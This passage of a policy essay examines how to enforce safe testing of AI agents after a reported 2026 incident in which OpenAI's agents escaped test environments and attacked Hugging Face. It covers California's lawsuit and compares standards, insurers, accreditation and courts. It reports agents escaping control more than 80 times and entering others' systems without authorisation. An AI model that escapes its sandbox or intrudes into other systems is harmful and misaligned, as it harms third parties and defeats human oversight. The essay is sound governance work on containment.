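California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its testing on 16 November 2026, without waiting for a federal law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

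According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems without authorisation. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, because the potential harm to the public outweighed the social value of testing unsafely. No court has ruled on either claim.

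CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation, that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. The company replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also cited the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Similar problems at other companies are relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but they are not a full defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

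The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

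The suit has clear advantages as a way to enforce a standard. It needs neither OpenAI's consent nor a new law, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence it would not otherwise publish. California also brought the case even though it benefits heavily from the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

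But a lawsuit comes after the damage, in this case four months after. This one also concerns only one company, and a judge has no special knowledge of sandboxes. If the state wins, someone will have to tell the court what a "secure" environment is, and the obvious sources are the practices that companies and national institutes have written. The American practices appeared three months after the Hugging Face attack, so it would be unfair to judge OpenAI's conduct in July by them, but much fairer to apply them to a similar accident in 2027.

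Liability could also discourage honesty. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI's own disclosures, and other companies may decide to search their records less thoroughly. National Law Review advises companies to consider running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. This advice is normal, but following it could hide the findings that other testers most need. A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring incident reports while lowering penalties for companies that find and disclose their own accidents promptly.

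Insurers could enforce a standard before an accident by refusing to cover any high-risk evaluation without a record of the isolation check. A small evaluator would have to comply or risk ruin. The largest developers could pay for damage themselves, so this pressure would be weakest on the companies with the most dangerous models. Insurers also have too few past incidents to set prices with much confidence.

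### Would a standard be out of date within months?

A detailed standard would probably become outdated between reviews. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says that the bodies that approve international standards review them every few years, and that the standards encode practices developed over decades. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. If that trend continued, a standard left unchanged for three years would apply to models about 150 times as capable on the same measure as those available when it was written (2^(36/5) ≈ 147). With yearly reviews, the models would be about five times as capable by the next review.

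Frontier AI risk management also lacks a stable scientific consensus, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper notes that most AI-specific risk standards were developed for narrower systems, and warns that new frontier safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may undermine it. Writing today's company practices into an international standard could therefore preserve mistakes as well as good ideas.

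However, some rules stay useful much longer than others. A requirement to use a particular virtualisation product could become useless as soon as a model found a flaw in that product. A requirement to confirm before each run that no machine has an unapproved connection would still make sense for much stronger models. So would a requirement that the model attacking the sandbox be at least as capable as the model under test, because this check gets harder to pass as models improve.

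The formal standard or law should set lasting requirements and leave the methods to guidance that institutes can revise quickly. Every serious incident should prompt a review, and guidance that nobody has reviewed for a year should lapse. Evaluators would still need time to adapt to each change, but some changes, such as fixing a security flaw in their sandbox, cannot wait for a standards committee to meet.

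### The routes compared

| Route | Speed | Expertise | Independence from developers | Reluctant developers | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed practice | Weeks | Very high | Low | Can stay out | Developers can withhold models from evaluators; little in the other direction |
| National institutes | Months | High | Good, but governments can interfere | Can stay out | None, unless contracts, courts or laws adopt the guidance |
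| International agreement | Years, or less among a few countries | High | Good | Depends on each member's laws | Depends on each member's laws |
| Accreditation and pooled funding | Probably years to set up | Depends on how many good firms exist | Potentially the best | Can stay out while the scheme is optional | Withdrawal of accreditation |
| Legal duties and courts | Often years | Low without outside help | Good, but open to political pressure | Included, within the court's or regulator's jurisdiction | Penalties and orders |

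The rule on verified isolation would work differently under each:

| Route | Who writes the rule | Who checks | If a tester skips the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed practice | Developers and evaluators | Each party to the contract | The developer may withhold its next model |
| National institutes | An institute, with industry advice | Usually the tester itself | Probably nothing, unless there is an accident |
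| International agreement | Several institutes | One institute, on behalf of the others | The other members may refuse to recognise the test |
| Accreditation | The accrediting body | Its inspectors | The evaluator may lose its accreditation |
| Legal duties and courts | A legislature or regulator, or a judge after harm occurs | A regulator or court-appointed expert | Penalties or an order to stop testing |

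These routes work better together than alone. National institutes seem best placed to write the rules because they have technical knowledge and no product to sell, but they need developers' and evaluators' experience to get the details right. Separate accredited inspectors should check the test environments, including the institutes' own. The law could then require every developer and evaluator to verify isolation, keep the record, and tell victims about intrusions, but only for high-risk tests.

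Such a law could be short, because the guidance would contain the technical detail. The law would deal with unnoticed connections like the one at Irregular, but not with approved ones like AISI's.

Until a legislature acts, developers and evaluators can put the same three duties into their contracts. A developer that tests its models alone has no such contract, so unless it invites an outside inspector, only the developer will judge whether its tests are properly isolated.
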